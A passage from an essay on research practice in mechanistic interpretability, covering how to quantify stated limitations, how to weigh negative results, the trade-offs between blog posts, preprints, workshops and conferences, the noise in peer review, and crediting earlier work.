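Lindsey and colleagues were right to put the main limitation in the introduction, since many readers never reach the discussion. But their figure of a quarter is hard to use. They say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they don't define "satisfying" or give the number of prompts. If it meant 10 out of 40 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 14 to 40 per cent. For 100 out of 400, it would be about 21 to 29 per cent. Either range would apply only to prompts like the ones they chose. Another team could give a more useful figure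 by fixing a list of prompts in advance and recording the outcome for each.

The researchers also write that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

### Negative results

Nanda values well-supported negative results and failed replications, and thinks better of researchers who publish them than of those who overstate a weak positive result. But he points out that a method can fail because the researcher made a mistake or had bad luck.

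Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a method is sound. A sound method works for an experienced researcher 80 per cent of the time and for a beginner 30 per cent of the time, and an unsound one never works. After the experienced researcher fails, the probability that the method is sound falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

A beginner can make a negative result more convincing by using the same code to reproduce a known positive result, trying a reasonable range of settings, and saying how large an effect the experiment could have detected. A specific claim such as "SAE probes did not beat logistic regression on these datasets" also tells readers what the researchers tested, while "SAE probes don't work" is too broad.

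### Where to publish

The usual formats suit different kinds of work:

| Format | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Quick, with room for doubts, intuitions and failures | Nobody has to check it, and academics may not see it |
| Preprint, a paper posted online before review | Quick, and easy for academics to find and cite | No review before it appears |
| Workshop paper, for a smaller event usually attached to a conference | Some review, with a lower bar for acceptance | Less weight as a credential |
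| Conference paper | Outside scrutiny and a recognised credential | Slow, and reviewers may favour novelty |

Nanda thinks newcomers overestimate how good their work has to be for a preprint or workshop paper. He also likes researchers to use an accompanying blog post or the paper's first appendix to share practical knowledge, such as which steps were hard, what they misunderstood for months, and what they suspect but can't prove. Reviewers might object to some of this in the main text, but it can save the next researcher weeks.

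Supporters of informal publication also doubt that peer review is reliable. Nanda cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two groups of reviewers judged some of the same papers. By his account, one group would have rejected half of the papers that the other selected as spotlights. This shows that acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. Reviews can still be useful, because a reviewer can find a missing control even when reviewers disagree about acceptance.

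Academic critics object to the neglect of earlier work as well as to errors. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that the mechanistic community formed separately from existing interpretability research on language. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that many researchers in natural language processing criticised the newcomers for rediscovering methods already used in the field. Supporters of mechanistic work replied, it says, that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because researchers who offer deeper explanations can still credit the people who developed the methods.

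Informal publication can include some of the same safeguards, as it did for the attribution graph papers. Anthropic published them on its own site after people from other institutions, including Belinkov and Nanda, had commented on a draft. Ameisen and colleagues credit the basic method for building the graphs to a NeurIPS paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, later collaborated on replications and extensions. Anthropic's involvement meant this wasn't a fully independent check, and few research groups can expect so much attention. Someone whose blog post would otherwise get no expert readers has more to gain from submitting the work to a workshop.
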